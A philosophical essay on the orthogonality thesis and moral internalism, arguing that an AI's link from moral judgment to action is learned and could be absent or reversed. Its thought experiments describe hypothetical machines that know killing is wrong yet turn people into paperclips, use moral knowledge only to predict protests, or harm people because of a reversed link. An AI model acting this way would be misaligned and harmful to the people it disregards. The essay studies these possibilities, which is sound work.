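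James Lenman, whom May discusses, thinks that if Roberta had no earlier desire, she would be no easier to understand than the radio man. Her wanting to help would make as little sense as wanting to put parsley on the moon on learning that there is none there. May replies that a theory with this result must be mistaken, since everybody finds Roberta's desire understandable, unlike the desire to put parsley on the moon. On May's view, believing an act right already shows what the believer sees in its favour.

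The direction of a link matters on May's test. If the accounting program of the previous section reports an error because it judges that reporting is right, the judgment looks like a reason. With a reversed link, the program stays silent because it judges that silence is wrong, so it acts on a judgment that counts against the act. That is at least as odd as the radio man's case. It would make sense if the program saw something attractive in wrongdoing, as a rebellious teenager might, but then this further attitude would explain the silence.

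Wallace's test is stricter. A process of thought counts as reasoning only if it happens because the thinker believes it conforms to a norm of reason. The accounting program has no beliefs about norms, so its judgment merely triggers the action, whichever way the link points. Humans might also fail this test fairly often.

A link can be more than a mere trigger even if training could have made it different. Smith (1989) finds in Philippa Foot's earlier work, and in Peter Railton and Thomas Scanlon, the view that moral education gives many people a desire to do what they believe they should, and does so "entirely contingently". A woman who keeps her promises because of her upbringing still has a reason to keep them. The radio man's problem is that he sees nothing good in what he does, and that would be true however he had acquired the habit.

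A trigger may be enough for Bostrom's thesis, depending on what it sets off. If the belief that a radio is off only makes the man's arm jerk, he has no goal. But if he hunts for a socket when the radio is unplugged and drives to the shop when its batteries are flat, then turning on radios is a goal he pursues for its own sake, and he could be extremely clever about it. The orthogonality thesis requires final goals of this kind, but they don't have to be intelligible. A reversed link that led a machine to plan would support the thesis even if none of the machine's judgments ever served as its reason for acting.

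### The fork

The defender of the reply has to say what a link is, and either answer has a cost.

If the link is a desire, the reply only restates ordinary Humeanism. In judging that reporting is right, the program merely learned how to get something it already wanted. The objector claimed that some judgments motivate whoever makes them without help from a desire, and the defender has not granted any example of this. Higher-level orthogonality then means only that desires about right and wrong can vary as much as other desires, which was already part of Bostrom's thesis. In the earlier formula G = f(J, L), where links and judgments together fix a system's goals, L would itself consist of goals.

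If the link is not a desire, the defender has conceded that a judgment can produce a new goal by itself in a suitably built system. The defender can then no longer rely on Hume's argument that beliefs never do this. Higher-level orthogonality becomes a separate thesis about dispositions, and someone has to show that dispositions to form goals from judgments can vary freely while intelligence stays the same.

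A change to the accounting program suggests one way to test which kind of link a machine has. Suppose the program assigns a probability of 0.5 to the customer having agreed to the charge. Silence rates 0.9 for rightness if the customer agreed and −0.6 if not, so its average is 0.15. Reporting rates 0.8 either way. With a link weight of 1 and the original payoffs, the program scores silence at 0.20 and reporting at 0.77, so it reports.

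Suppose the program can phone the customer first. If it desires to do what is right and plans accordingly, it has a reason to call. Half the time it would learn that silence was the better act and score 0.95 instead of 0.77, an expected gain of 0.09. Since payoff has a weight of 0.1, it would sacrifice up to 0.9 of payoff to make the call. A program whose link only turns ratings into choices would not call, because it acts on whatever ratings it has and nothing in it aims at doing right.

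The test is less decisive for a more capable agent, which might judge that it ought to check before acting. A disposition of May's kind would turn that judgment into a desire to phone. The two agents would then differ only when they had not considered whether to check.

Humeans also can't assume that Sinhababu's account of people applies to machines. He defends his theory only as a contingent truth about human psychology and leaves open that nonhuman agents could work differently. His simplicity argument starts from hunger, thirst and lust, which a language model lacks. In his 2008 dissertation, Sinhababu holds that a desire necessarily causes pleasure when its satisfaction becomes more likely. By that standard, a machine that felt nothing would have no desires, however persistently it pursued its goals, so its links would have to be something other than desires.

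### How each side can answer

A Humean does best to say that the link is a desire and that this doesn't weaken the reply. The Humean denies step 2 of the objection, that some judgments necessarily motivate, and an answer can succeed without conceding anything. Talking about links is still useful because it lets the Humean argue with people who reject Hume.

Sinhababu makes a similar offer in a footnote. He imagines Pinkerton, who watches Roberta's film, pictures the workers' situation as vividly as she does, and understands the facts equally well. But Pinkerton dislikes working-class people and is a little sadistic, so he looks for a summer job as one of management's anti-union thugs. Sinhababu uses the example to argue against the idea that imagination alone can motivate. He adds that anti-Humeans who agree about imagination may replace "desire" in the example with whatever states they think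 do the motivating. This is very nearly the reply to the objection from motivating judgments. Pinkerton doesn't yet have a reversed link, though. He agrees with Roberta about the facts, but he may well think the strikers deserve what they get. For a reversed link, he would have to agree that the workers were suffering an injustice and side with management because of it.

A rationalist should say that the link is not a desire, and that some links are more rational than others. A disposition to want what one judges right is part of being rational, and something is wrong with a person who lacks it or has the reverse disposition. But such people can exist on this view. May accepts that some people simply make the transition from judgment to desire and others don't. Wallace remarks that people are irrational much of the time, so no rationalist should hold that the belief and the desire necessarily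 go together. So both reject Hume without endorsing the strong form of step 2. To threaten the orthogonality thesis, they would have to add that a sufficiently intelligent system will also be rational in this respect.

An intermediate view, which Smith calls desire-rationalism and Wallace discusses, holds that the link is a desire that every fully rational agent must have. A defender who calls the link a desire therefore hasn't settled the matter, because the desire might not be optional for a rational agent. Smith thought the choice between this view and Wallace's own mattered little. Wallace disagrees, and gives the example of an amoral person who becomes decent. If desire-rationalism is true, that change resembles a religious conversion, since no reasoning leads to the new desire. On Wallace's view, the person could have reached it by reasoning, and an argument might have helped. Anyone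 who hopes to persuade a badly trained machine to adopt better goals has to hope that Wallace is right and that the machine's dispositions are the kind he describes.

Intelligence might bring the right link with it, because Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence already includes skill at means-ends reasoning. A system that had a goal and knew how to achieve it, but was never moved to take the necessary steps, would achieve nothing, and nobody would call it a capable agent. So at least one link, from ends to means, can't vary freely. Some critics of desire-based views make a parallel argument about norms. *Against All Reason?* describes them as claiming that the requirement to take the means to one's ends holds whatever one desires, and that anyone who grants one such norm has no principled reason to refuse others. But the paper itself argues that no interpretation of the requirement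 can satisfy two conditions that any real norm must meet.

Even if we grant the first norm, there is a principled place to stop when the subject is intelligence in Bostrom's sense. A planner stops working without the link from ends to means. But if its link from "this is wrong" to avoidance were reversed, it could, as far as logic goes, predict and plan as well as before. Higher-level orthogonality therefore needs a "more or less", as Bostrom's original did, to exempt the links that make up competence. If Railton is right that moral sensitivity may be entangled with general problem-solving, some moral links may also be exempt in the systems developers actually train.

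## A superintelligence that knows what is right and is unmoved

If a planner can keep its skill when the link between judging an action wrong and avoiding it is missing or reversed, the same should be true of a superintelligence that has worked out the whole truth about ethics. It would turn everyone into paperclips despite knowing exactly why it shouldn't.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, set out what would rule such a machine out, first in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) and again in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He combines three claims:

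- Moral realism: an objectively true morality exists.
- Moral cognitivism: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is. (Philosophers more often use this term for the view that moral judgments are beliefs.)
- Moral internalism: knowing the true morality compels any sufficiently intelligent agent to act on it.

He calls these claims together the Moral Realism Tall Order. If they all hold, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would give up making paperclips, unless the true morality required it to make them.

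Even if moral realism is true and a superintelligence knows what is right, it need not act accordingly unless internalism, the view that moral judgments motivate, also holds. Häggström imagines a superintelligence that wants only to win at Go and works out, correctly, that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments. It carries on because it doesn't care about the commandments. Learning that they are the true morality would change its plans only if that knowledge motivated it.

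Even the full Tall Order might not protect anyone. Häggström recalls a possibility discussed by Bostrom, that the true morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that knew this and acted on it would convert matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best arrangement.

Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but admits that one of his own arguments assumes it is false. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a brilliant paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched had never aimed to maximise paperclips, only to make them until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal. Making paperclips until something worthier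 turns up is also very nearly a judgment-driven goal, so he and Lindenfors may partly disagree about whether a link between judgment and action counts as part of a goal.

Armstrong suggested to Häggström that the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order could be compared by counting the final goals an agent could settle on as it reflects. Most goals are possible if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only one is if the Tall Order is true. Häggström adds that the number could be somewhere in between. The reply from learned links suggests that the number would depend on those links, because agents that know the whole moral truth make the same moral judgments, so differences in what those judgments lead them to pursue must come from their links.

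In the PhilPapers figures given earlier, about 65% of metaethicists accept realism and 41% accept internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung expects the real share to be lower, though the totals alone are compatible with anything from about 7% to 41%. Externalism, which denies any necessary connection between moral judgment and motivation, was slightly more popular than internalism, at about 45%. In departments that the organisers could compare across both years, the survey's own results show internalism falling from 35% in 2009 to 30% in 2020, while externalism rose from 30% to 33%. Even these figures overstate support for the Tall Order, because an internalist needn't think that the motivation is strong enough to govern what an agent does.

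### Bostrom's defences without Hume

Bostrom has three ways to save his thesis if beliefs can motivate by themselves.

An agent's standing desires might be strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. When silence paid 20, for example, the accounting program with a link weight of 1 judged that it should report, but the money outweighed that judgment. The philosopher John Danaher objects in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they should motivate very strongly, because a moral belief supplies a decisive reason. But an agent can judge a reason decisive and still be barely moved by it, as people are when they put off a difficult apology they know they should make.

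A commenter on *Superintelligence 9* objects to the same defence on different grounds. The commenter argues that we can measure a motive's strength only against other motives, so saying that desires could always outweigh beliefs means saying that beliefs motivate weakly. On this view, Bostrom's position is still close to Hume's.

His second suggestion is that a highly intelligent agent might lack the motivating beliefs. It could be flawless at means-ends reasoning but lack a faculty it would need to understand the moral facts fully. Danaher at first found this hard to reconcile with Bostrom's definition of intelligence, since good planning needs accurate beliefs about the world. By 2014 he was more sympathetic, because a planner needs the beliefs that help it get what it wants, and these might not include true beliefs about ethics. He compares this to Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural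 selection favours whatever helps genes survive, which could include false beliefs.

Bostrom's remaining suggestion is a mind so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires. Danaher objects that this restates the thesis, because Bostrom says only that such a mind would support the thesis if someone could build the mind to pursue any goal. The objection seems fair. Arbital gives a more definite example, a paperclip maximiser that calculates only how many paperclips an action would produce and which actions would produce a lot. It never considers which outcome is better or what would justify its choice. When it takes a man apart for his atoms, it doesn't disagree with him about the value of his life. This machine has beliefs, so it isn't quite Bostrom's alien mind, but it makes no judgments of its own about what is good or right.

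| Defence | Does the machine reach true moral judgments? | Do they move it? | Why it can still make paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding desires | Yes | Yes, but not enough | Another desire outweighs them |
| Missing beliefs | No | They would if it had them | It never makes them |
| Alien mind | No | There is nothing to move it | Its goal doesn't depend on beliefs |
| Learned links | Yes | Only as training has arranged | The link is missing, weak or reversed |

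Those who reply that the link between moral judgment and action is learned grant the objector most of what Bostrom withholds in his defences of the orthogonality thesis. They accept that the machine has every true moral judgment, and that in some machines such judgments outweigh everything else. They deny only that this must be so in every machine.

The defence from overriding desires, though, is compatible with the claim that moral judgments motivate every agent that makes them, whereas the reply has to reject that claim to allow for missing or reversed links. The difference would show in behaviour. A machine with overriding desires would spare people whenever doing so didn't reduce the number of paperclips it made. One with no moral link wouldn't bother, and one with a reversed link might make fewer paperclips in order to harm people.

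### Predicting people's morals

As described earlier, one forum post argues that a machine can't plan around people without learning the morality that guides them. This counts against the suggestion that a superintelligence might lack moral beliefs. The post allows exceptions for goals that people wouldn't notice, or would notice too late, and for machines powerful enough to ignore how people react. It also acknowledges that implicit moral knowledge might not motivate a machine.

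To predict people, a machine needs to know what they think is right, but it doesn't need to think so itself. A caterer who has studied Jewish dietary law can predict which dishes her observant guests will refuse, then go home and eat a bacon sandwich without any conflict. She believes that her guests judge eating pork to be wrong, but internalism applies only to people who judge for themselves that something is wrong.

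People are also often mistaken about ethics. A machine predicting how a plantation owner would vote in 1800 needs to use his opinion of slavery, because it would get his vote wrong if it relied on the fact that slavery is wrong.

The objector can improve the argument by supposing that moral truths partly explain people's moral views, so that people who learn more facts and think harder tend to move towards the truth. A machine might then best predict how people will react to something new, such as a technology nobody has debated yet, by working out what is actually right. It would then have found wrongness itself rather than a list of local opinions, and it would know which of its plans were wrong.

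This improved version makes it less plausible that a superintelligence that had to deal with people would stay ignorant of ethics, but it doesn't show that ethical knowledge would motivate the machine. The machine could use its knowledge of wrongness only to predict protests, much as a burglar uses his knowledge of what people value to decide which drawers to open.

The distinction between predicting judgments and making them is also a problem for defenders of the reply. A machine that only predicts what people would say may not be making moral judgments at all, so it isn't an example of moral judgment without the link to action. A more convincing example would be a machine that answered the question of what is right, even when most people disagreed. It would tell them they were wrong about some practice, give reasons, and change its mind when it learned a relevant fact.

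### Does an unmoved machine judge at all?

A strong internalist will say that even this machine makes no moral judgments if its apparent judgments never move it. Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument and shows that it doesn't help the objector.

He starts from amoralists, the usual counterexample to internalism. An amoralist understands morality very well in theory, and might teach it or give excellent moral advice, but has no inclination to act on it. Psychopaths and some patients with brain injuries may be real cases. Strong internalists usually allow that such people exist, but deny that they sincerely judge anything to be wrong. Perhaps an amoralist uses "wrong" in what the philosopher R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, roughly to mean "what people call wrong", or hasn't fully mastered the concept.

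Strong internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligence that states that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies that the machine's statement was not a sincere moral judgment, which Dung writes is "not comforting."

Dung's point is that internalism says what counts as a moral judgment, and makes no prediction about what moral judgments will cause. A distinction drawn by Tresan, a philosopher writing in the *Journal of Ethics*, makes this more exact. The word "necessarily" can have a wide or a narrow scope. Let M stand for "is a moral judgment" and A for "comes with motivation", and read the box as "necessarily":

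wide: □∀s (Ms → As)

narrow: ∀s (Ms → □(s exists → As)).

Marriage shows the difference. It is necessarily true that every husband is married, but it doesn't follow that a particular husband had to be married to exist. If he divorces, he stops being a husband but still exists.

On the wide reading, cutting the link between judgment and action leaves the state in the machine in place, but that state no longer qualifies as a moral judgment. It still responds to evidence of harm and deceit and still produces correct answers in an ethics exam. On the narrow reading, the state can't exist without the motivation, so cutting the link would remove the state, and the machine would lose any ability that depended on it.

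The usual evidence for internalism fits the wide reading. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, note that we would probably doubt the sincerity of someone who said that eating meat was wrong but showed no motivation to avoid it. This doubt is evidence about when we are willing to say that a person has made a moral judgment, not about whether the mental state behind the person's words could have existed without the motivation. Tresan argues more generally that the usual arguments for internalism support only a version compatible with every view of moral psychology.

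Ordinary speakers disagree about whether someone who is unmoved by morality can really understand or believe that an act is wrong, though the answer doesn't change how dangerous that person is. The philosopher Shaun Nichols described a psychopath called John, who has killed people for their money and says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Of 26 students, 85% said John really understands that it is wrong. Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated the study word for word with 93 people online, and only 48% said so. They suspected that people credit someone like John with understanding more readily than with belief, and after further studies with other stories they concluded that most people use some internalist conception of moral belief. Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*,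 found little support for the best-known versions of internalism. Björnsson and colleagues reply that the stories in that study left open whether the characters had some slight motivation.

### What the reply loses, and what the machine keeps

If strong internalism is true, the reply needs some revision. According to the reply, three machines could make the same judgment while their links varied in direction or were missing. A strong internalist will accept that a machine has made the judgment only if its link points toward what it judges right. In the accounting program, a weight of 0 or −1 would mean that the program didn't really judge reporting to be right. Higher-level orthogonality, as originally worded, would then be false of moral judgments.

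But a positive weight can be tiny. With a weight of 0.01 and the original payoffs, the program scores reporting at −0.022 and silence at 0.044, so it stays silent. It has some motivation to report, which is all that strong internalism requires, but it would report only if the money hardly mattered. This is Bostrom's defence from overriding desires, which strong internalism does not rule out.

A defender of the orthogonality thesis can also describe missing and reversed links without calling the machine's state a judgment. The defender can say that machines with the same accurate sense of which acts are harmful, deceitful or unfair can differ in what that sense makes them do, and this description keeps everything that matters for safety.

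It also shows that "judgment" is ambiguous in the objection. Step 1 was that a sufficiently intelligent system will arrive at true judgments, and step 2 was that some of these necessarily motivate it. If a state can count as a judgment without motivating, step 1 is plausible for a machine that studies ethics, but step 2 is false. If only states that motivate count, step 2 is true by definition, but step 1 then requires intelligence to supply the motivation along with the moral knowledge, which is what the objector set out to prove.

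The label also doesn't change what the machine can do. A strong internalist who learned that the accounting program had a weight of 0 would stop saying that the program judged reporting to be right. But it would still detect the overcharge, rate both acts as before, and keep the money.

The objector has a better response, which is that being moved may be part of understanding. People may make some moral discoveries because they are disturbed by something their neighbours accept, and a machine that nothing disturbs might miss those discoveries. It would then be worse at ethics, and perhaps at predicting reformers. This is possible, but it would narrow the thesis only a little unless the machine were also worse at engineering, strategy and persuasion. Railton makes a claim of this kind when he suggests that moral sensitivity is entangled with general problem-solving. Dung reports that Railton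 draws partly on cognitive deficits in psychopaths. That is the right kind of evidence, but it comes from human brains, and a machine might acquire the same abilities another way.

### Internalism with conditions, and internalism for every mind

Many internalists hold only the conditional version, and in that case the reply needs no change. An agent that fails the condition, whatever that condition is, can make a full moral judgment and remain unmoved. So the objector has to show that intelligence ensures the condition is met.

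Some internalists say that moral judgments move any agent who is psychologically normal, but this condition is hard to apply to a machine. If it means "normal for a human", a superintelligence almost certainly doesn't meet it. If it means "normal for machines of its kind", then what counts as normal depends on how developers usually train them. Machines trained in much the same way might all be moved by their moral judgments, but because of their training rather than their intelligence.

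Practical rationality is a more promising condition for the objector, since a superintelligence sounds like the most rational thing there could be. Bostrom defines "intelligence" narrowly enough to exclude this kind of rationality, a move Danaher calls a dubious definitional game. Danaher suspects that a good enough planner couldn't remain indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, the way Parfit's imaginary man does. But it is hard to see which planning skill would end the man's indifference. He would be a terrible planner if he were trying to minimise his lifetime pain, but he isn't, and he may be an excellent planner for the strange thing he does want.

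Arbital, in an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, names a much more ambitious doctrine, "universalist moral internalism". It says that, by the very definition of rightness, knowledge of what is right must motivate any entity that understands it. Yudkowsky doesn't think most modern internalists believe this. On his reading, they hold something closer to the view that a person who calls an act right is claiming, among other things, that it motivates him. The universalist doctrine openly contradicts the orthogonality thesis, and he lists six ways to resolve the conflict:

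1. Believe that the reasoning about paperclip maximisers must contain a hidden flaw.
2. Deny that the paperclip maximiser is intelligent, even while it builds Dyson spheres.
3. Deny that it truly understands what is right, even if it predicts everything people will say and think about the subject.
4. Reject orthogonality, and hold that the paperclip maximiser must have some defect that makes it less capable.
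5. Accept nihilism, on the grounds that a true moral argument would have to compel everyone and no moral argument compels a paperclip maximiser.
6. Give up universalist internalism as a claim about what agents will actually do.

Denying that the machine is intelligent changes how we describe it, but not what it does. The same is true of denying that it truly understands, as Dung's strong internalist does. Appealing to a hidden flaw leaves the argument still to be made. An engineer could test only the claim that the machine has a defect, by naming a task at which the paperclip maximiser should fail and checking whether it does.

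The reply from learned links takes the sixth option, since it denies that moral judgments must motivate everything that makes them.

Nihilism would not help the objector. Danaher points out that if greater intelligence led machines to see that nothing was worth pursuing for its own sake, they would all converge on a belief that neither requires nor rules out any goal. Yudkowsky thinks the argument for nihilism undermines itself, because the paperclip maximiser doesn't care whether the case for paperclips compels everyone. A moral realist can also more simply deny that a true moral argument has to persuade every possible mind.

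## A mind built to reject any argument: does the reply prove too much?

Yudkowsky had already argued in a 2008 blog post, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, that no argument, about morality or anything else, persuades every possible mind. He imagines a mind in which a certain transistor outputs +3 volts at time T, showing that it has just accepted some persuasive argument. He then imagines a near-copy with a tiny trapdoor under that transistor. At time T a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so the copy rejects the argument.

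The grey man breaks no law of physics, since the builders put him there. Yudkowsky writes that an argument could persuade every mind only if a little blue woman whom nobody had built appeared and strangled the grey man. He concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it is a property of minds".

He rejects the idea of a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that reads the program's code and overrules the bad parts. In his view, the code is the AI, so there is no separate AI to give it to. He thinks that stripping out every assumption to find the ghost would leave something no more able to reason than a rock.

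A reader suggested in the comments that we could teach an AI what people think about right and wrong and let it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code would run to make that judgment, and where the code would come from. The reader answered that if anyone already knew this, the AI wouldn't be smarter than a human. That is fair, but it doesn't help the objector much, because code that nobody understands still has a history, and a different history could have produced different code.

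Yudkowsky holds that a mind's response to any argument depends on how the mind is built. This is an early and very general form of the reply from learned links, which is that a mind's moral judgments, and the actions that follow them, depend on its training.

The grey man acts at a different point in each case. In Yudkowsky's example he stops the mind from accepting the argument, which would count as an altered judgment in the toy agents. To reverse a link, he has to act later, after the mind accepts that an act is wrong but before it does anything about it. Yudkowsky's argument allows for both, since it covers beliefs, decisions and movements. But the grey man may do much more damage at one point than at the other.

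### The debate at one remove

An objector can grant that links between judgment and action vary, but still say that some are better justified than others and that a brilliant machine would notice. Arbital describes a similar move as repeating the whole debate "at one remove". Let V rank outcomes by how good they are, and let P rank them by how many paperclips they contain. A paperclip maximiser acts on P, but the objector says it can surely see that V is more justified.

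That question introduces another ranking, W, which orders rankings by how justified they are. One answer is that the machine has its own version of W, with P at the top. Yudkowsky distrusts this answer because it pictures the machine as arguing with us about justification. Someone could then ask whose version of W is more justified, and the debate would start again a level higher.

He prefers the machine described earlier, which only counts paperclips and so computes neither V nor W. Even when it rewrites its own code, it calculates only how many paperclips will exist if the new code runs. If it makes paperclips for a billion years, we learn nothing about whether making paperclips is justified.

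This is a good defence of Bostrom's thesis, but the reply from learned links can't borrow all of it. The reply grants that the machine makes moral judgments, so the machine does compute V, and if it is good at philosophy it probably computes W as well. It might even conclude that its own link from V to action points the wrong way. The defender then has to say that this conclusion also needs a link before it can affect what the machine does, and that training could have left that link out. As with Carroll's tortoise, some step has to happen simply because the mind works that way. (A machine that did act on such conclusions, and revised its own links, would raise the separate question of stability.)

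So the objector gains nothing by going up a level, because the defender can always put another grey man there. This should worry the defender too, since a reply this easy might also work against claims nobody doubts.

### The parity objection

The grey man could do his job just as well under the transistor that signals acceptance of 2 + 2 = 4. We can also describe a truck-driving program that believes the bridge is down, and believes that if the bridge is down then driving on means falling into the river, but doesn't draw the conclusion. It rejects modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A". Another possible mind learns backwards, so the more often something happens, the less it expects it to happen again.

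According to the parity objection, the possibility of a mind with a reversed moral link does not show that intelligence is independent of moral conduct. A mind could also be built to reject any argument, but nobody infers from this that intelligence is independent of logic, or that a superintelligence might just as easily get its sums wrong as right.

The objection doesn't threaten Yudkowsky's own conclusion. He wanted to show that nothing can owe its validity to an argument that persuades every possible mind, and he applies this to reasoning from evidence as well as to ethics. Treating the two alike even helps the moral realist. In their *Introduction* to a volume on "companions in guilt" arguments, Cowie and Rowland describe a strategy of answering sceptics about morality by showing that their arguments would also undermine things in good standing. If arithmetic can be objective although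 some possible mind rejects it, so can morality. But the orthogonality thesis is not a claim that morality is subjective, so the objection threatens only the use of odd possible minds as evidence for the thesis.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments counts possible minds. A trillion bits can specify about 2 to the power of a trillion minds, and each is a chance for a claim about all minds to be false or for a claim that some mind exists to be true. Arbital concedes that, to a sceptic, this supports the existence of minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5 as well as it supports the existence of minds that want paperclips. Such minds might exist and still be feeble or contorted.

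A commenter on the Arbital article compared the argument to claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers, when none does. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the counting argument only to loosen a prejudice about what machines must want, and that stronger arguments came later. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, similarly objects that arguments about possible minds show only that almost any pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically and physically possible. The grey man therefore supports only the claim of logical possibility, not the stronger claims about training.

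Christine Korsgaard's "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986), which Russell examines in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, gives a version of the parity argument that doesn't mention possible minds. A proof convinces a rational person who follows it, and if someone follows it but remains unconvinced, we find fault with her and not with the proof. Korsgaard thinks reasons for action work the same way. They move a rational person unless something such as rage, grief or illness interferes, and we need no special mechanism to explain why they move her, just as we need none to explain why proofs convince her. On this view, a superintelligence unmoved by reasons for action would have the same sort of defect as one that couldn't accept a proof.

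Russell replies that the analogy is weakest where Korsgaard needs it, because a belief doesn't move anything, but a reason for action has to move a body, and she never explains how. He compares the case with fire. Damp might explain why a flame fails to light something, but it wouldn't explain how flames light dry things.

Russell's reply may work for people, but it does little to help the defender when the reasoner is a trained machine. In a neural network, the path from evidence to belief and the path from judgment to action are both numerical computations that the network had to learn in training. If the two kinds of link differ in a way that matters to the thesis, the difference must be in what a machine loses when someone reverses them.

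### What a reversal costs

Suppose someone draws five balls from a barrel and gets four red and one white. If every proportion of red was equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next ball is red:

(red balls seen + 1) / (balls seen + 2) = 5/7.

Yudkowsky says he could produce another mind that obeys Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, but answers 2/7 because it began with a different belief about the barrel. One such mind is certain that the barrel started with six red balls and six white, and that nobody puts balls back. After those five draws, two red balls and five white remain, so the chance of red is 2/7. Each red ball drawn makes this mind expect red less, which is correct if the barrel really is like that. A third mind, which treats each draw as the toss of a fair coin, answers 1/2 whatever it sees. The link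 from evidence to belief is normal in the first mind, reversed in the second and missing in the third, much like the weights of 1, −1 and 0 in the accounting programs.

A mind runs into trouble when it learns backwards everywhere. Suppose it always swaps the colours in Laplace's formula, and it draws from a huge barrel in which 80% of the balls are red. After 100 draws, 80 of them red, Laplace's rule puts the chance of red at 0.79 and the swapped rule puts it at 0.21. If a mind using each rule bets on the colour it thinks more likely, the first wins 80% of its bets and the second wins 20%, which is worse than guessing at random. More experience only makes the second mind surer of the wrong colour. Its record of failure won't correct it either. Yudkowsky jokes that such minds defend their method on the grounds that it has never worked before, since they expect that a method that has always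 failed will start working.

This loss doesn't depend on what the mind wants. A paperclip maximiser that bets in order to buy steel loses its money, and so does a relief worker who bets in order to buy rice. Reversing the link from "this is wrong" to avoidance causes no such loss. The accounting program with a weight of −1 was just as accurate about the overcharge as the honest one.

The reply would prove too much if "capable" only meant "convinced by the arguments we approve of", because anyone could then add moral arguments to the list and declare the paperclip maximiser incapable. But we can measure capability by counting winning bets, which every agent with a goal has reason to care about, without mentioning logic or morality. Learning backwards makes an agent do badly on this measure, but reversing its link between moral judgment and action does not.

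Arbital illustrates the same difference with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered you a million dollars for every paperclip you made. You would have no special intellectual difficulty making many of them, so neither should a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake. Now suppose the aliens offered to pay you for learning backwards. You could cheat by predicting in the ordinary way and announcing the opposite, but you would still be learning forwards. If you really learned backwards, your bridges would fall down. Theorists have also written down idealised agents, with vast computing power, that will pursue any goal someone supplies. Arbital notes that no otherwise effective design lets someone choose its answer to 2 + 2 in the same way.

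How much a reversed belief link harms a mind depends on how much the mind uses it. The original grey man interferes with one transistor once, and a mind could easily survive that. A civil engineer might build excellent bridges even if no evidence could persuade her that the Earth is billions of years old, but she would probably do badly in oil exploration. A capable mind needs most of its learning to run the right way, especially the learning its work relies on, but it doesn't need every inference to be sound.

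Two reversals can also cancel out. A mind that learned backwards and always bet on the colour it thought less likely would win 80% of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs of planners and reward functions have the same structure. In this case it would be more natural to say that we had misread the mind, and that what we took for doubt about red was confidence in it. So capability constrains the whole route from evidence to success rather than each link separately. A mind with a reversed moral link doesn't need a second reversal to succeed, because it can get from evidence to paperclips without using that link.

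### Links on the border

Some links from judgment to action also matter for capability. Suppose a machine plays a game with two large barrels of balls, one 80% red and the other 80% white. A coin toss selects one barrel, and the machine has to say which. It may first draw three balls from the selected barrel for free, putting each one back. A correct answer wins money, which would help the machine achieve its goals, whatever they are.

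| Machine | Chance of naming the right barrel |
|---|---|
| Ordinary links | 90% |
| Judges that drawing is worthwhile but doesn't draw | 50% |
| Draws, but learns backwards | 10% |
| Learns normally, but names the barrel it thinks less likely | 10% |
| Pursues what it judges wrong, other links ordinary | 90% |

The machine that names the less likely barrel has reversed the link between judging something the best means and doing it. Korsgaard imagines a milder case, a being that can work out the means to its ends but isn't motivated by that knowledge. Whether such a being is intelligent depends on the definition. If it answered every question about means and never acted, it would be a superb planner, and Bostrom's definition would probably count it as intelligent. Armstrong says "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence", meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with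 limited knowledge and resources. By that standard, the being is efficient only at giving advice, which fits the earlier conclusion that a capable agent needs the link between judgment and action.

Admitting this exception is a smaller concession than it seems. In *What's Special about Humeanism*, Hubin (1999) splits the Humean theory of reasons into two claims. The first, pure instrumentalism, is that whoever has a reason for an end has a reason for the means. The second is that reasons ultimately come from a person's desires and concerns. Hubin thinks the first is nearly indisputable and defends it against counterexamples. In one, the Devil offers a cold ale to a hiker who badly wants one, in exchange for the soul of the hiker's child. Hubin replies that the hiker may have a reason to accept, but one so heavily outweighed that it would be misleading to mention it. Pure instrumentalism leaves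 open where ends come from, so even someone who rejects Hume can accept it.

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard argues that the means-end principle can't stand alone, because nothing could require us to take the means to our ends unless other principles directed us to adopt certain ends. She may be right about requirements, but training can make a machine reliably take the means to its ends whether or not any norm requires it to.

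The objector can make a better case by questioning how finely links divide. A machine that handles thousands of different tasks might not learn a separate link for each. It might learn one general link, from "this is what I have most reason to do" to doing it. If it also came to judge that other people's suffering gave it a reason to act, that judgment would move it through the same link that made it competent, and a reversed moral link would require a special exception, rather like a grey man. Logic doesn't favour the general link over a narrower one from "this makes the most paperclips" to action. Which one training produces is an empirical question, and I don't think the thought experiments help answer it. People are imperfect evidence for the general link too, because, as Hubin says, they sometimes have no motivation at all to do what they judge they have most reason to do.

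Language models provide some evidence about the link from knowing the means to acting on them. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) studied the knowing-doing gap, a model's failure to act on what it knows. The models explained correctly how to solve a task 87% of the time. But even when the explanation was correct, 64% of their actions were greedy, meaning that they took the best-looking option so far instead of exploring. Models with 2 billion parameters tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in their context, regardless of its reward. Models with 27 billion mostly didn't do this, but they were still greedy. These models are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems, but they show that knowing the best means doesn't automatically produce the action.

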